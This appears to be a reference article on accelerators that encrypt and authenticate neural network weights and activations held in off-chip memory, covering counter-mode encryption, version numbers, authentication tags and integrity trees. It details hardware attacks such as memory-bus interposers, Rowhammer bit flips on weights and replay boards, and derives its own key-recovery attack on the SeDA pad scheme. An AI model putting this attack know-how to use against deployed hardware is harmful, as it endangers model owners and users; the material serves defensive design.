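# Secure neural network accelerators that encrypt or obfuscate weights in untrusted memory

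## What an accelerator keeps in memory, and who could tamper with it

A neural network accelerator is a chip designed to run neural networks fast. Examples include graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the neural processors inside phones. In most accelerators, a piece of silicon called the compute die does the arithmetic, while separate memory chips hold the network's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the network does. Someone with access to those memory chips, or to the wires that lead to them, may be able to copy a model that cost millions of dollars to train, or change how it behaves. To prevent this, researchers have designed accelerators that encrypt data when it leaves the compute die, check it for tampering when it comes back and, in some designs, disguise where it lies in memory.

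### One layer, from memory to die and back

Each layer of a neural network takes an array of numbers, combines it with the layer's own weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and passes the resulting array to the next layer. Arrays of numbers like these are called tensors, and the tensors passed between layers are called activations. *MgX* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) describes how data moves for a single layer during inference, which means running a trained network. The accelerator fetches the input x and the weights w from DRAM (dynamic random-access memory, the main memory in most computers), computes y = w ∗ x, and stores y back in DRAM as the input for the next layer.

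The compute die rarely has room for a whole layer, so it moves tensors in pieces called tiles. For example, a weight matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns fills about 134 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Cut into squares of 128 by 128, it becomes 4,096 tiles of about 33 kilobytes each. The accelerator copies one weight tile and the matching part of the input into its on-chip memory, multiplies them, adds the products to a running sum and fetches the next tile. When the sum for one piece of the output is complete, it writes that piece to DRAM.

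Software fixes this schedule before the network runs. In *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, a survey of attacks and defenses, Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out that accelerators generally follow predetermined data movements, without the conditional branches of ordinary programs. Designers can use that regularity to reduce the overhead of memory protection, but an eavesdropper can exploit it too. Tile shapes can also differ between layers. One layer may write its output in 1-by-3 tiles and the next may read that output in 2-by-2 tiles, which complicates any scheme that attaches a checksum to each tile.

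During inference the accelerator only reads the weights, while it constantly rewrites the activations. During training it also rewrites the weights at every step. After each forward pass, it works backward through the layers, computes a gradient g that determines how to adjust the weights w, and replaces w with w − αg, where α is a small step size.

This traffic exists because large models do not fit on the chip. On-chip memory is SRAM, which is fast but takes up much more silicon per bit than DRAM. *GuardNN* (Hua, Umar and colleagues, 2020) simulated a chip modeled on Google's first TPU, with 24 megabytes of on-chip memory and 16 gigabytes of DRAM. A language model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs 140 gigabytes, nearly 6,000 times that chip's on-chip memory. Smaller networks overflow it too, since *BARE-AI* (2026) puts the typical size of a network's weights at tens to hundreds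 of megabytes. Some designers of phone-class chips kept the whole model inside a protected region of on-chip memory, but according to *Tessera* (2026) this limited them to models of about 4 megabytes. Tessera's design keeps only the tile in use readable on the chip and leaves the rest encrypted in DRAM.

Besides weights and activations, a language model stores a key-value cache in memory. The cache holds intermediate results for the text so far, so the model doesn't have to recompute them at every new word. *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (2026) lists this cache among the assets that need secrecy, because it contains users' prompts.

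### Three places for memory

How easily an outsider can reach an accelerator's DRAM depends on where the manufacturer puts it. DDR memory, which is standard in servers and used by some accelerators, comes on modules that plug into sockets on the circuit board. Anyone who can open the machine can pull out a module or insert a small circuit board between the module and its socket. Most consumer graphics cards use GDDR, which the card maker solders to the board around the GPU. An attacker can still probe the wires that cross the board, but attaching the probe takes more skill. Phones and other small devices typically use low-power DRAM, which the accelerator often shares with the main processor.

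High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits inside the same package as the compute die. Each stack consists of several DRAM dies on top of a base die, and a silicon interposer connects the stack to the processor, according to the market research firm TrendForce (2025). One HBM4 stack holds up to 48 gigabytes and moves 2 terabytes per second, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix showcases world's first HBM4*. The connections are thousands of microscopic wires buried in the package. Lee and colleagues conclude that bus snooping does not apply to this kind of memory, and note that some GPU threat models therefore treat HBM as being as trustworthy as the die. NVIDIA, the largest maker of datacenter GPUs, takes that position.

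A sealed package keeps probes out, but it does not guarantee that the chips inside, which come from different companies, can be trusted. TechInsights' *SK hynix H5VG7HMD83X020R D1z 16 Gb HBM3 DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* describes a package from one of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, in which six 16-gigabyte memory stacks from the Korean firm SK hynix surrounded NVIDIA's die. Three companies supply nearly all HBM. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK hynix 50% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. The DRAM market as a whole is a little less concentrated, with Samsung at 38%, SK hynix at 25%, Micron at 24% and China's CXMT at 10%.

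Every read and write to the stack passes through the base die. SK hynix made its own base dies through HBM3E, then turned to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC for HBM4, as TrendForce reported. DIGITIMES Asia's *SK Hynix deepens TSMC ties with HBM4, advances memory-logic integration* confirms the use of TSMC's logic process. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die in its own 4-nanometer process, according to Park Ji-eun (2026) in the Korean outlet iNews24. Both processes are designed for processors and leave room for far more circuitry than a simple relay needs. The extra room is useful for performance, but it also makes it easier for a dishonest insider at the designer or the factory to hide malicious circuitry.

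### Confidentiality, integrity and freshness

Suppose an accelerator stores a model weight of 0.75 in DRAM. Confidentiality means that an attacker who reads the memory cannot learn the weight's value.

Integrity means that the attacker cannot change the value without the accelerator detecting it. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, flipping just the highest exponent bit turns 0.75 into about 2.6 × 10³⁸, which would swamp every other number in the layer.

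Freshness means that the accelerator gets the most recent value. If the owner retrains the model and the weight changes from 0.75 to 0.25, an attacker who kept a copy of the old memory contents could put the 0.75 back. The restored data is not forged, because the accelerator itself once wrote it, so freshness needs its own defense. The same attack works on activations, which the accelerator overwrites with every new request.

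Accelerators protect data in memory mainly with two cryptographic tools, block ciphers and authentication tags. A block cipher uses a secret key to turn a fixed-size block of data into random-looking bits, which only someone with the key can turn back. The standard choice, AES (the Advanced Encryption Standard), works on blocks of 128 bits, enough for eight 16-bit weights. *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Xuan, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) points out that if each block is encrypted separately with the same key, identical blocks of data give identical ciphertext, which reveals patterns in the data. Encryption alone also doesn't detect changes, so the accelerator computes an authentication tag, a short checksum that depends on both the data and a secret key, and stores it with the data. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the tag and checks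 that the two match. An attacker without the key cannot produce a valid tag for altered data, but can still restore an old block along with its old tag, and the pair will pass the check.

### What different attackers can do

The mildest attacker reads memory without changing it. In the poster *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) recorded the traffic of DDR5 server memory using an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its socket. Their secondhand equipment cost under $1,000, while an earlier estimate for such a setup was about $170,000. The memory was encrypted deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gave the same ciphertext. By matching repeated ciphertexts, the team recovered a key that Intel processors use to prove their identity. The interposer covered only one of at least sixteen memory channels, so they had to modify the operating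 system to steer the data they wanted onto it. That attack targeted server processors, but Lee and colleagues describe one on a commercial accelerator for small devices. The attackers chilled the host's DRAM, which makes its contents linger without power, then restarted the machine abnormally and read out the model.

A stronger attacker can change data, sometimes without physical access. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of DRAM so often that electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows. *GPUThor* (2026) extends the attack to GPUs whose memory uses error-correcting codes to repair stray bit errors. Random flips do little harm to most networks, so the attacker has to choose which bits to flip, and the methods for choosing them generally require full knowledge of the model. In work that Lee and colleagues review, flipping 10 to 20 bits chosen this way reduced an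 image classifier to random guessing, and a separate Rowhammer attack flipped about 20 chosen bits within 100 seconds. An inference accelerator does not rewrite its weights, so the damage persists through every later request. Attackers with access to the bus can also move a valid encrypted block to the wrong address.

Replay, the return of old data, requires a device that can store or redirect memory contents. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built one for less than 50 euros. Their board, Battering RAM, behaves normally during server startup, then silently redirects addresses, "allowing corruption or replay of encrypted memory" (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). It works against DDR4 servers from both Intel and AMD. Neither company's server chips would have detected the old data because, as Chuang and colleagues explain, memory encryption lost its integrity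 and replay protection when confidential computing moved from PCs to servers. KU Leuven says such a board might be installed by datacenter maintenance staff or for large-scale government surveillance.

Encryption hides the data an accelerator reads and writes but not the memory addresses, and some attackers can infer a network's structure from those addresses alone. When the accelerator writes a region and soon afterward reads it back, the region probably holds an activation, and the moment between the write and the read marks the boundary between layers. Regions that it only reads hold weights. Lee and colleagues report that attackers have used such clues to reconstruct the number of layers and the sizes of the tensors. Common software makes the pattern easier to recognize. *CloakLM* (2026) observes that frameworks such as PyTorch and vLLM place weights in large contiguous regions and read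 them in a predictable order.

The last kind of attacker adds a malicious circuit, called a hardware trojan, to a chip during design or manufacture. The trojan usually stays dormant during factory tests because its harmful payload runs only after a trigger, such as a rare data value. A trojan in a memory module, a DRAM die or an HBM base die could in principle carry out any of the attacks listed so far. It would need no probe, so the package offers no protection against it. Researchers have built such memory trojans, and a later section covers whether encryption stops them.

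### The rule the research designs share

Most of the research designs draw the trust boundary, the line between trusted components and everything else, around the compute die. GuardNN, by Hua and colleagues, states this rule most clearly. They trust only the accelerator, assume that nobody can observe or alter its internal state, and treat the off-chip memory and even the host processor that issues the accelerator's commands as hostile. This relies heavily on the manufacturer, who must build each chip faithfully, embed a secret key in it and issue a certificate for it. *SeDA* (2025) uses the same boundary, as do Xuan and colleagues, whose attackers may monitor, intercept, modify or replay anything that crosses it.

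Commercial vendors, by contrast, exclude physical attacks from their threat models. After the DDR5 attack, AMD announced no mitigations in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), saying that physical attacks are out of scope for its technology, and Intel repeated this position in *TEE.fail* (2025). *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out requirements for very high security, notes the same exclusion in commercial threat models for accelerators.

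The research designs also have exclusions. GuardNN treats the structure of the network (how many layers it has and how large they are) as public. This largely removes the address problem, because if the addresses and timing depend only on the structure, someone watching them learns nothing about the weights or the user's input. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that this reasoning fails for networks that skip work depending on the data. It fails similarly for mixture-of-experts language models, which pick a different subset of weights for each word. GuardNN also doesn't protect a company that regards its architecture as a trade secret.

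GuardNN, SeDA, and Xuan and colleagues also leave out power and electromagnetic leakage. A chip's power draw and radio emissions vary with the data it processes, and someone with the right instruments can sometimes infer that data from them. For now the omission looks more serious for the network's structure than for its weights. Several teams have recovered layer counts and tensor sizes. Weights are harder to extract because thousands of multipliers running at once obscure the signal, and Lee and colleagues report that an attempt on a commercial accelerator did not fully succeed even on very simple networks. The designs also don't guarantee availability, because memory that returns garbage or nothing can always halt the accelerator.

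*Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* departs from the shared rule by allowing that the main chip itself may contain a trojan. It relies instead on a smaller block of reprogrammable logic on the same chip, which monitors the rest for signs of attack.

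## Encrypting tensors without storing a counter for every block

If everything outside an accelerator's die is untrusted, the accelerator has to encrypt each tile when writing it to memory and decrypt it when reading it back, ideally without slowing the memory down. Most of the research designs use counter-mode encryption, which is fast but requires that the chip never use the same counter twice under one key. Processors meet this requirement by storing a counter for every small block of memory. A neural network's schedule is so regular that an accelerator can compute most of its counters instead of storing them.

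### Why a counter must never repeat

In counter mode, AES never processes the data itself. The chip takes the memory address of a 128-bit block, joins it to a version number that changes each time the chip rewrites the block, and encrypts the result with its secret key. The output is 128 random-looking bits, called a pad. The chip then XORs the pad with the data, which means that it flips every data bit that lines up with a 1 in the pad:

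ciphertext = data ⊕ AES(key, address ‖ version)

Here ⊕ is XOR and ‖ joins two bit strings. XORing the same pad a second time restores the data, so encryption and decryption are the same operation. XOR also acts on each bit separately, so anyone who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. This is why designers pair counter mode with an authentication tag.

Counter mode is popular mainly because it hides the delay of AES. With direct encryption, a chip cannot start decrypting until the ciphertext arrives. In counter mode, it can compute the pad while it waits, leaving only an XOR. Zuo, Hua and colleagues (2019), in *A Secure Encryption Scheme for Deep Learning Accelerators*, simulated both methods on a GPU and found counter mode more than three times as fast.

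The counter doesn't have to be secret, only unique. Suppose that a chip encrypts an old value and a new value with the same pad. An attacker who recorded both ciphertexts can XOR them, and the pad cancels out:

ciphertext₁ ⊕ ciphertext₂ = data₁ ⊕ data₂

If retraining changes a weight from 0.75 to 0.25, its bfloat16 encoding changes from 0011111101000000 to 0011111010000000, and the XOR of the two is 0000000111000000. If a company has fine-tuned an openly published model, the old weight is public, and XORing it with that difference gives the new one. Zeros are even more revealing, because the ciphertext of a zero is the pad itself. Activations often contain long runs of zeros.

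Deterministic encryption, which Chuang and colleagues exploited in DDR5 servers, leaves out the version. A common form, AES-XTS, mixes the address into each block, so a ciphertext repeats only when the chip writes the same data to the same address. A chip may write weights once and then only read them, in which case repeats reveal little beyond whether a block changed between two releases of a model. Activations are more exposed, because an attacker who can submit requests under the same key as a victim could guess the victim's input, run it, and confirm the guess if the ciphertexts at the same addresses match.

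### What a processor has to store

A general-purpose processor cannot predict how often a program will write to a given address, so it has to store the version numbers, and there are too many to fit on the chip. Intel's SGX, a processor feature that sets aside protected memory regions called enclaves, originally stored a 56-bit version for each 64-byte block. MgX, by Hua and colleagues, notes that this adds about 11% to storage and memory traffic. The versions are that wide because a processor that runs out of them must change its key and re-encrypt its memory. A program that rewrote one block 100 million times a second would use up 32-bit versions in 43 seconds and 56-bit versions in about 23 years.

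For a language model with 70 billion two-byte weights, this scheme would add about 15 gigabytes of version numbers to 140 gigabytes of weights. Nearly all the version numbers would be identical because the chip writes each weight only once.

The stored versions also need protection, because an attacker who can replace data can replace its version too. SGX guarded them with an integrity tree, a hierarchy of checksums whose root stays on the chip. *Seculator* (2022) attributes most of the overhead of conventional secure processors to walking through this tree and to cache misses. The original SGX protected only 128 megabytes of memory. *TNPU* (2022), a neural processor design by Lee, Kim and colleagues, reports that Intel dropped both the counters and the tree and switched to AES-XTS when it extended encryption to the whole memory of its servers. Server memory therefore lost its protection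 against replay.

### Versions from the network's own schedule

An accelerator can avoid this trade-off by computing the right version whenever it needs one. In MgX, Hua and colleagues reduce the problem to two conditions. Each write to an address must use a version that is new for that address, or a pad repeats. Each read must use the version of the latest write, or the chip decrypts the data into noise. Different addresses can share a version because the address is already part of the counter. A whole tensor can therefore have a single version, as long as the chip writes each of its addresses only once. Stoian, Aimoniotis and colleagues note in *Efficient Memory Encryption for Neural Network Accelerators* that the storage needed for versions therefore grows with the number of tensors, not their size.

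MgX needs two registers on the chip. One counts how often the weights have changed, and its value serves as the version number of every weight. During inference, this count increases only when someone loads a new model. During training, it increases at each update, since each update rewrites all the weights.

The other register counts inputs. For activations, the chip forms the version by joining this count to the number of the layer that produced them. For example, when the chip processes input 1,000, it writes the output of layer 12 with the version (1000, 12), and layer 13 reads it with the same version. When the chip processes input 1,001, it overwrites the same memory with the version (1001, 12), so the pad is new. If a layer writes its output several times because partial sums don't fit on the chip, the layer gets a separate number for each write.

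Each gradient reuses the version number of its corresponding activation. The chip stores the two at different addresses, so their encryption pads still differ. During training, the input register counts iterations.

The layer number is already in the accelerator's control unit, so MgX only has to add the two registers to keep count. Because versions never leave the chip, MgX also needs no integrity tree. With 64-bit versions, a network of fewer than 256 layers needs 8 bits for the layer number, which leaves 56 bits for the input count. The chip can therefore process 2⁵⁶ inputs, about 7 × 10¹⁶, before it must change its key. At a million inputs per second, that would take about 2,300 years.

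Memory accesses can vary between runs. Reads can come in any order because they don't change any versions. A network can also skip writes, as long as it never reads the skipped locations. Hua and colleagues checked this in software with several methods that prune a network while it runs. With one of them, an image classifier made between 1.9 and 2.2 million activation accesses per image, but the versions still depended only on the layer number and the registers.

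The 2020 formulas don't mark whether a version number belongs to weights or activations, so the two can coincide. After 257 training steps, the weights have version 257, which is the same 64-bit number as the activation version for input 1, layer 1. If the chip stored activations at an address early in training and later stored weights there under the same key, it could repeat a pad. Adding one bit for the data type would prevent this, as would keeping weights and activations in separate memory regions.

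### Designs in which software keeps count

MgX assumes that the accelerator tracks its position in the network. Many accelerators don't, because a program on the host processor schedules their work and sends them one instruction at a time. GuardNN, by Hua's team, handles this case without trusting the host. Its accelerator keeps its own write counters, one for inputs and one for output writes since the latest input. To read activations, it uses a version number that the host sets for a range of addresses with the SetReadCTR instruction.

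Hua and colleagues point out that the host's version number only affects decryption. If the number is wrong, the chip generates the wrong pad and computes on noise. It still encrypts the results before they leave the die, and no instruction lets the host see them unencrypted. To expose data, the host would have to make the chip repeat a version number while writing, but it has no control over the write counters. The host can still corrupt the result, which compromises integrity but not secrecy. GuardNN also picks a new memory key whenever a session starts and the counters return to zero, because under the old key the chip would repeat its old pads in order.

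TNPU relies on trusted software instead. Its accelerator shares a chip with a CPU, and an enclave on the CPU keeps a table with one version per tensor. When a matrix multiplication writes its output in tiles, the software splits the tensor's entry into one entry per tile, increments each entry when its tile is written, and merges the entries once they all reach the same count. Across the networks tested, the table took 1.3 kilobytes on average and 7.5 at most. But TNPU uses these versions only in the authentication tags and encrypts the accelerator's data with AES-XTS. It therefore detects old data, but an observer can still see when a ciphertext repeats.

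*SoftVN* (Umar, Hua and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to ordinary processors, where caches complicate it. A cache can push a half-finished block out to memory at any moment, so a single write in the program may reach DRAM as several. SoftVN adds a 256-byte buffer that holds each block until the program has finished with it. Trusted software supplies the version for reading, and the hardware adds one to get the version for writing. The hardware then raises an exception unless the new version is higher than the last one stored in memory, so a software bug cannot make a pad repeat. This check requires SoftVN to keep storing versions for writable data in DRAM, but reads no longer have to wait for them.

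Tensors also move between a CPU's memory and an accelerator's. CPUs protect memory one cache line at a time (typically 64 bytes), while accelerators work in much larger pieces. *TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) addresses this mismatch by having both sides protect whole tensors. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) object in *SecNPU* that *TensorTEE* still relies on the CPU's hardware to check the data while the accelerator is computing, which adds communication time.

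SecNPU also addresses a problem caused by including the address in the counter. When a tensor moves to the accelerator's memory, its address changes, so its old pads no longer work and the chip would normally have to encrypt the tensor again. Peng and colleagues give the accelerator a small table that translates each large block's new address back to its old one, so the chip can compute the original pads. To make the accelerator independent of the CPU in this way, they go back to ordinary counters and keep the recent ones in a 32-kilobyte cache on the chip.

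### A worked case: serving a language model

MgX's neural network examples are mostly image classifiers that handle one input at a time. Serving a large language model to many users at once is a harder test. Suppose the model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, of 128 numbers each, for every token (a word or part of a word). At two bytes per number, each token adds 328 kilobytes to the key-value cache.

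The weights fit MgX's rule well because the chip only reads them. But if the server loads a second model, or a small add-on that adapts the first, without removing what is already there, the value in the weight register increases and no longer matches the version of the older weights. The chip must therefore store one version per loaded model, which takes very little memory.

The key-value cache looks just as easy. For each new token, the chip appends a key and a value in every layer without changing the earlier ones, so it writes each address once per request. A single version number is enough for the whole request, as long as it comes from a request counter that never decreases. MgX's input counter would be awkward here if every token counted as an input, because a conversation of 10,000 tokens would have 10,000 different version numbers in its cache. If other users' tokens were processed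 in between, the chip could not calculate those numbers from the tokens' positions in the conversation.

Two common practices break the assumption that the chip writes to each address only once. The first is a memory layout that places the same component of successive tokens side by side, so that eight tokens share a 16-byte AES block. Each new token then rewrites a block that the chip has already encrypted. If the empty places held zeros, an attacker can XOR the block's old and new ciphertexts to recover the new token's component. Giving every token its own 16-byte blocks avoids this.

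The other is speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them. The large model writes cache entries for all the guesses, and the server discards the entries for the wrong ones. Entries for the correct tokens then go to the same addresses in the same request, so the pads repeat. The chip could avoid this by keeping the entries, which take about 1.6 megabytes for five tokens, on the die until it has accepted the guesses.

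Servers usually divide the cache into pages, for example of 16 tokens each, and give a page to another request when the first one finishes. This is safe if every request has a new number, but it breaks a scheme in which each request starts counting from zero. Umar and colleagues warn that software that reuses freed memory must remember the highest version that the memory has had. Pausing a request can cause the same problem, because if the server moves its pages out and later restores them, a page may land at an address that the same request previously used for different contents.

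Servers also often let requests that begin with the same instructions read the same cached pages. A request reading a shared page then needs the version belonging to the request that wrote it, not its own. The simplest way to solve all the page problems is to store one version per page on the chip and take a new one from a global counter whenever the page gets new contents. A page of 16 tokens across all layers fills 5.2 megabytes, so 40 gigabytes of cache has about 7,600 pages, and their versions take 61 kilobytes. SGX's scheme would need 4.4 gigabytes for the same cache.

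GuardNN would keep the cache secret even without such a table, because its write counter advances with every instruction that writes output. Reading the cache would be harder. Each token's entries would have their own version, so for a 10,000-token conversation the host would have to set as many as 10,000 address ranges per layer.

The rule still holds for the weights of mixture-of-experts models, even though these models choose a different subset of weights for each token. The choice changes only which weights the chip reads, and reads don't affect versions. Activations need more care when several experts work on one token and the chip adds up their results in DRAM. Each addition rewrites the sum, and the number of experts that have already contributed to a token depends on the input, so the chip can't derive the current version from the schedule. If the chip writes each expert's result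 to a separate place and adds them up on the die, it again writes to each address only once.

Training such a model can also break the weight rule. Hua and colleagues use one register for all the weights because each update rewrites them all. An expert that receives no tokens in some step may get no update, so its version falls behind the register. The chip can rewrite the idle experts anyway or keep a separate counter for each expert. A model with 256 experts in each of 80 layers would need 20,480 counters, or about 164 kilobytes.

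### A shortcut that exposes the key

Computing versions on the chip saves memory traffic, but the chip still has to produce the pads. One AES operation yields 16 bytes of pad, so a 64-byte block needs four operations. Fast AES engines are large: Xuan and colleagues list one that uses 78,800 logic gates to produce a pad every cycle, and a compact one that uses 9,200 gates but takes 11 cycles.

*SeDA* and its 2026 extension, by many of the same researchers, try to get by with a single AES operation per block, however many 16-byte pieces the block has. Using the same pad for every piece would be unsafe, as both papers explain. Zero is usually the most common value in a network's data, so the most common ciphertext in the block is probably the pad. SeDA therefore changes the pad slightly for each piece with the help of AES's round keys. AES scrambles its input in rounds, each with its own round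 key, and a public procedure called the key schedule derives all the round keys from the secret key. The engine has them at hand anyway, so the extra pads need only some XOR gates. With kᵢ for the round key that goes with piece i, the pad is:

padᵢ = AES(key, address ‖ version) ⊕ kᵢ

The analysis from here on is this reference's own derivation from the published algorithms and the AES key schedule, and not a result from the literature. XOR the pads of two pieces in the same block, and the part they share cancels out:

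padᵢ ⊕ padⱼ = kᵢ ⊕ kⱼ

The right side contains neither the address nor the version, so the difference between the two pads is the same in every block of memory for as long as the key stays in use. Whenever pieces i and j hold equal data, such as zeros, the XOR of their ciphertexts equals this constant. Random-looking 128-bit values would otherwise practically never coincide, so an attacker who records enough blocks can find the constant by looking for the value that recurs. The attacker can then compute dataᵢ ⊕ dataⱼ for every block in memory and, where one of the two pieces is zero, read the other.

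That would be serious enough, but for AES-128, the version with a 128-bit key, the constant can give away the key itself. SeDA's algorithm goes through the round keys in order, so neighboring pieces get adjacent round keys. Write one round key as four 32-bit words a, b, c, d and the next as a′, b′, c′, d′. The key schedule computes the second from the first:

a′ = a ⊕ g(d)

b′ = b ⊕ a′

c′ = c ⊕ b′

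d′ = d ⊕ c′

The function g rotates a word by one byte, replaces each byte according to a fixed table and XORs in a known constant. Each of these steps is reversible. Rearranging the four lines gives the XOR of the two round keys, word by word:

a ⊕ a′ = g(d)

b ⊕ b′ = a′

c ⊕ c′ = b′

d ⊕ d′ = c′

The attacker knows the left-hand sides. The last three lines give a′, b′ and c′, which are three quarters of the second round key. Reversing g in the first line gives d, and d ⊕ c′ gives d′. With one complete round key, the attacker can run the key schedule backward to recover the secret key. The constant in g depends on the round, so an attacker who doesn't know which round keys are involved has to try up to ten possibilities.

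The example key in the AES standard provides a check. In hexadecimal it is 2b7e1516 28aed2a6 abf71588 09cf4f3c, and the next round key is a0fafe17 88542cb1 23a33939 2a6c7605. Their XOR is 8b84eb01 a0fafe17 88542cb1 23a33939, whose last three words are the first three words of the next round key. Reversing g on the first word, 8b84eb01, gives 09cf4f3c, and XORing that with 23a33939 gives the missing word, 2a6c7605.

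When a block has more pieces than there are round keys, SeDA proposes feeding key ⊕ (address ‖ version) into the key schedule instead of the key alone. The difference between two pads then changes from block to block, so searching for a recurring value no longer works. But an attacker who knows the data in two neighboring pieces of a single block can still reverse the schedule as before, which yields key ⊕ (address ‖ version). Extracting the key from this is easy because the address is visible on the memory bus and the version is a count that an observer can estimate.

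The 2026 extension replaces the single round keys with random XOR combinations of them, using a different combination for each piece of a block. Xuan and colleagues count ten round keys for AES-128, which gives 1,024 possible combinations. The difference between two pads is then also an XOR of some of the ten round keys, so it can take only 1,023 nonzero values, one of which is the first round key. An attacker who has collected ten independent differences can generate all 1,023 values, try each as the first round key, and check which resulting secret key decrypts the recorded data into something sensible.

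The published algorithm doesn't specify whether the chip keeps one fixed selection of combinations or derives a new one for each block, only that decryption must use the same combinations as encryption. If the selection changes, the attacker can collect different differences from different blocks, and if it is fixed, a single long block may be enough. The simulated server chip moves 20 bytes per cycle, for which the compact AES engine would have to stretch each pad over 14 pieces. A run of zeros through such a block exposes 13 differences, usually enough to generate all the combinations. A 256-bit key would help little. It has 14 round keys, and the attacker would need two consecutive ones, which means testing about 270 million pairs, a quick task for an ordinary computer.

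Xuan and colleagues argue that their scheme is secure because AES output looks random to anyone without the key, and XORing a random-looking value with a fixed unknown value gives another random-looking value. They also argue that known attacks exploiting relations between keys are irrelevant, because the secret key never leaves the chip, the round keys only help to generate pads, and the address and version in each pad break any correlation. Each pad does look random on its own, but counter mode needs the pads to look random together, and two pads from the same block differ by a value that the address and version don't affect. The paper also describes the round keys as statistically independent, but in AES-128 any one of them determines all the others.

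The standard remedy is to give every 16-byte piece its own counter, which GuardNN does by including the piece's address in the counter. Each piece then requires a full AES operation. To keep up with 20 bytes per cycle, the simulated server chip would need two of the large engines, which total about 158,000 gates, instead of the compact engine's 9,200.

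## Detecting altered, moved and replayed data

Encryption doesn't prevent changes to data, so an accelerator also has to check what it reads back from memory. Designers must choose how much data each check covers, because checking small blocks adds memory traffic, while checking large ones may finish only after the chip has used the data.

### Editing a weight without the key

In counter mode, flipping a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the decrypted data. For example, bfloat16 encodes a weight of 0.5 as 0011111100000000, with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. If an attacker flips the second bit of the ciphertext, the chip decrypts the weight as 0111111100000000, which is 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. The attacker needs neither the key nor the weight's value. Nearly all weights in a trained network are smaller than 2 in magnitude, and every such weight has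 a 0 in that position.

Flipping the first ciphertext bit of a weight encrypted in counter mode reverses the weight's sign. An attacker who knows the weight, perhaps because a company reused some layers of a published model unchanged, can replace it with any other value by XORing the ciphertext with the bitwise difference between the old and new encodings. Known attacks that ruin an image classifier with 10 to 20 chosen bit flips would therefore work as well on counter-mode ciphertext as on unencrypted memory.

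AES-XTS takes away this precision. It encrypts each 16-byte block as a unit, so flipping one bit of ciphertext scrambles all eight bfloat16 weights in a block into values the attacker can't choose. The damage can still be severe, because all exponents are equally likely in a random bfloat16 number, and the chance that at least one of the eight weights exceeds a billion in magnitude is about 98%. XTS would therefore hinder an attacker who wants a car to misread a particular road sign, but not one who only wants to break the model. Networks with 8-bit integer weights are damaged less, because a scrambled weight stays between −128 and 127.

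### What the authentication tag covers

MgX, by Hua and colleagues, computes the authentication tag for each block in the standard way:

tag = H(key, ciphertext ‖ address ‖ version)

Here H is a keyed hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short value that nobody can predict without the key. To check a block, the chip recomputes the tag from the ciphertext it received, the address it requested and the current version number. An 8-byte tag has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, so an attacker making a million guesses per second would need about 580,000 years to try them all. A well-designed chip would also stop after the first failure.

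Each input to the hash helps detect a different attack. In a substitution attack, the attacker flips bits in the ciphertext or replaces it. This changes the first input, so the recomputed tag no longer matches the stored one.

In a relocation attack, the attacker copies a valid block and its tag to another address, or redirects the chip's request as the Battering RAM board does. The ciphertext and tag still match, but the chip computes the tag with the address it requested, so the check fails. If the tag left out the address, the block would pass, and the chip would decrypt it with the pad for the wrong address and compute with the resulting noise.

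In a replay attack, an old block and its old tag are put back at their original address, so only the version number differs from what the chip expects. For example, the memory might return layer 12's output for input 1,000 while the chip is processing input 1,001. The old tag was computed with version (1000, 12), but the chip computes its tag with (1001, 12), so the tags don't match.

Like the pads, the tags require unique version numbers. Many designs use AES-GCM, a standard that combines counter mode with a fast tag. To compute the tag, AES-GCM multiplies blocks of ciphertext by powers of a secret number, adds the products with XOR, and masks the sum with a pad. If a version repeats at the same address, the two tags have the same mask, so XORing them cancels it and leaves an equation whose only unknown is the secret number. An attacker who solves it can forge tags. A chip whose counters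 restart at zero also needs a new tag key for each session, or data recorded in an earlier session would pass the check.

### Replay and the integrity tree

If the versions are in DRAM, an attacker can restore them along with the old data and tags, which is why SGX needed an integrity tree. To build one, the chip groups the stored versions, say eight at a time, and computes a checksum for each group. It then groups the checksums in the same way and repeats the process until only one remains. This root stays on the die. To restore an old version, the attacker would also have to restore every checksum above it, including the root, which the attacker can't modify. The tree doesn't need to include the data, because each block's tag already depends on its version.

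The drawback is that reads and writes can take many steps. With 64-byte blocks, 16 gigabytes of memory has about 268 million versions, which take ten rounds of grouping. Each write to a block changes every checksum between its version and the root. For each read, the chip must follow the same path upward until it reaches a checksum it has already verified and still holds in a cache.

MgX avoids the tree by computing its version numbers on the chip, where an attacker can't replace them, so only the tags remain in memory. TNPU, by Lee and colleagues, still needs a tree, but only to protect its version table of a few kilobytes.

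In GuardNN, also by Hua and colleagues, a dishonest host could restore activations that the chip wrote earlier for the same input and supply their old version number, and the tag check would still pass. To expose this, the chip hashes the sequence of instructions it executes, including their version numbers, and signs that hash along with hashes of the input, weights and output. A remote user who knows the correct sequence can then tell that something was wrong, but only after the computation has finished.

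### How much data one tag should cover

Designers can reduce the cost of tags by making each one cover more data. For the language model with 70 billion weights and 80 layers, 8-byte tags would cost the following:

| Data covered by one tag | Extra memory traffic | Tags for 140 GB of weights |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes | 12.5% | 17.5 GB |
| 512 bytes | 1.6% | 2.2 GB |
| One 33-kilobyte tile | 0.02% | 34 MB |
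| One 1.75-gigabyte layer | almost none | 640 bytes |

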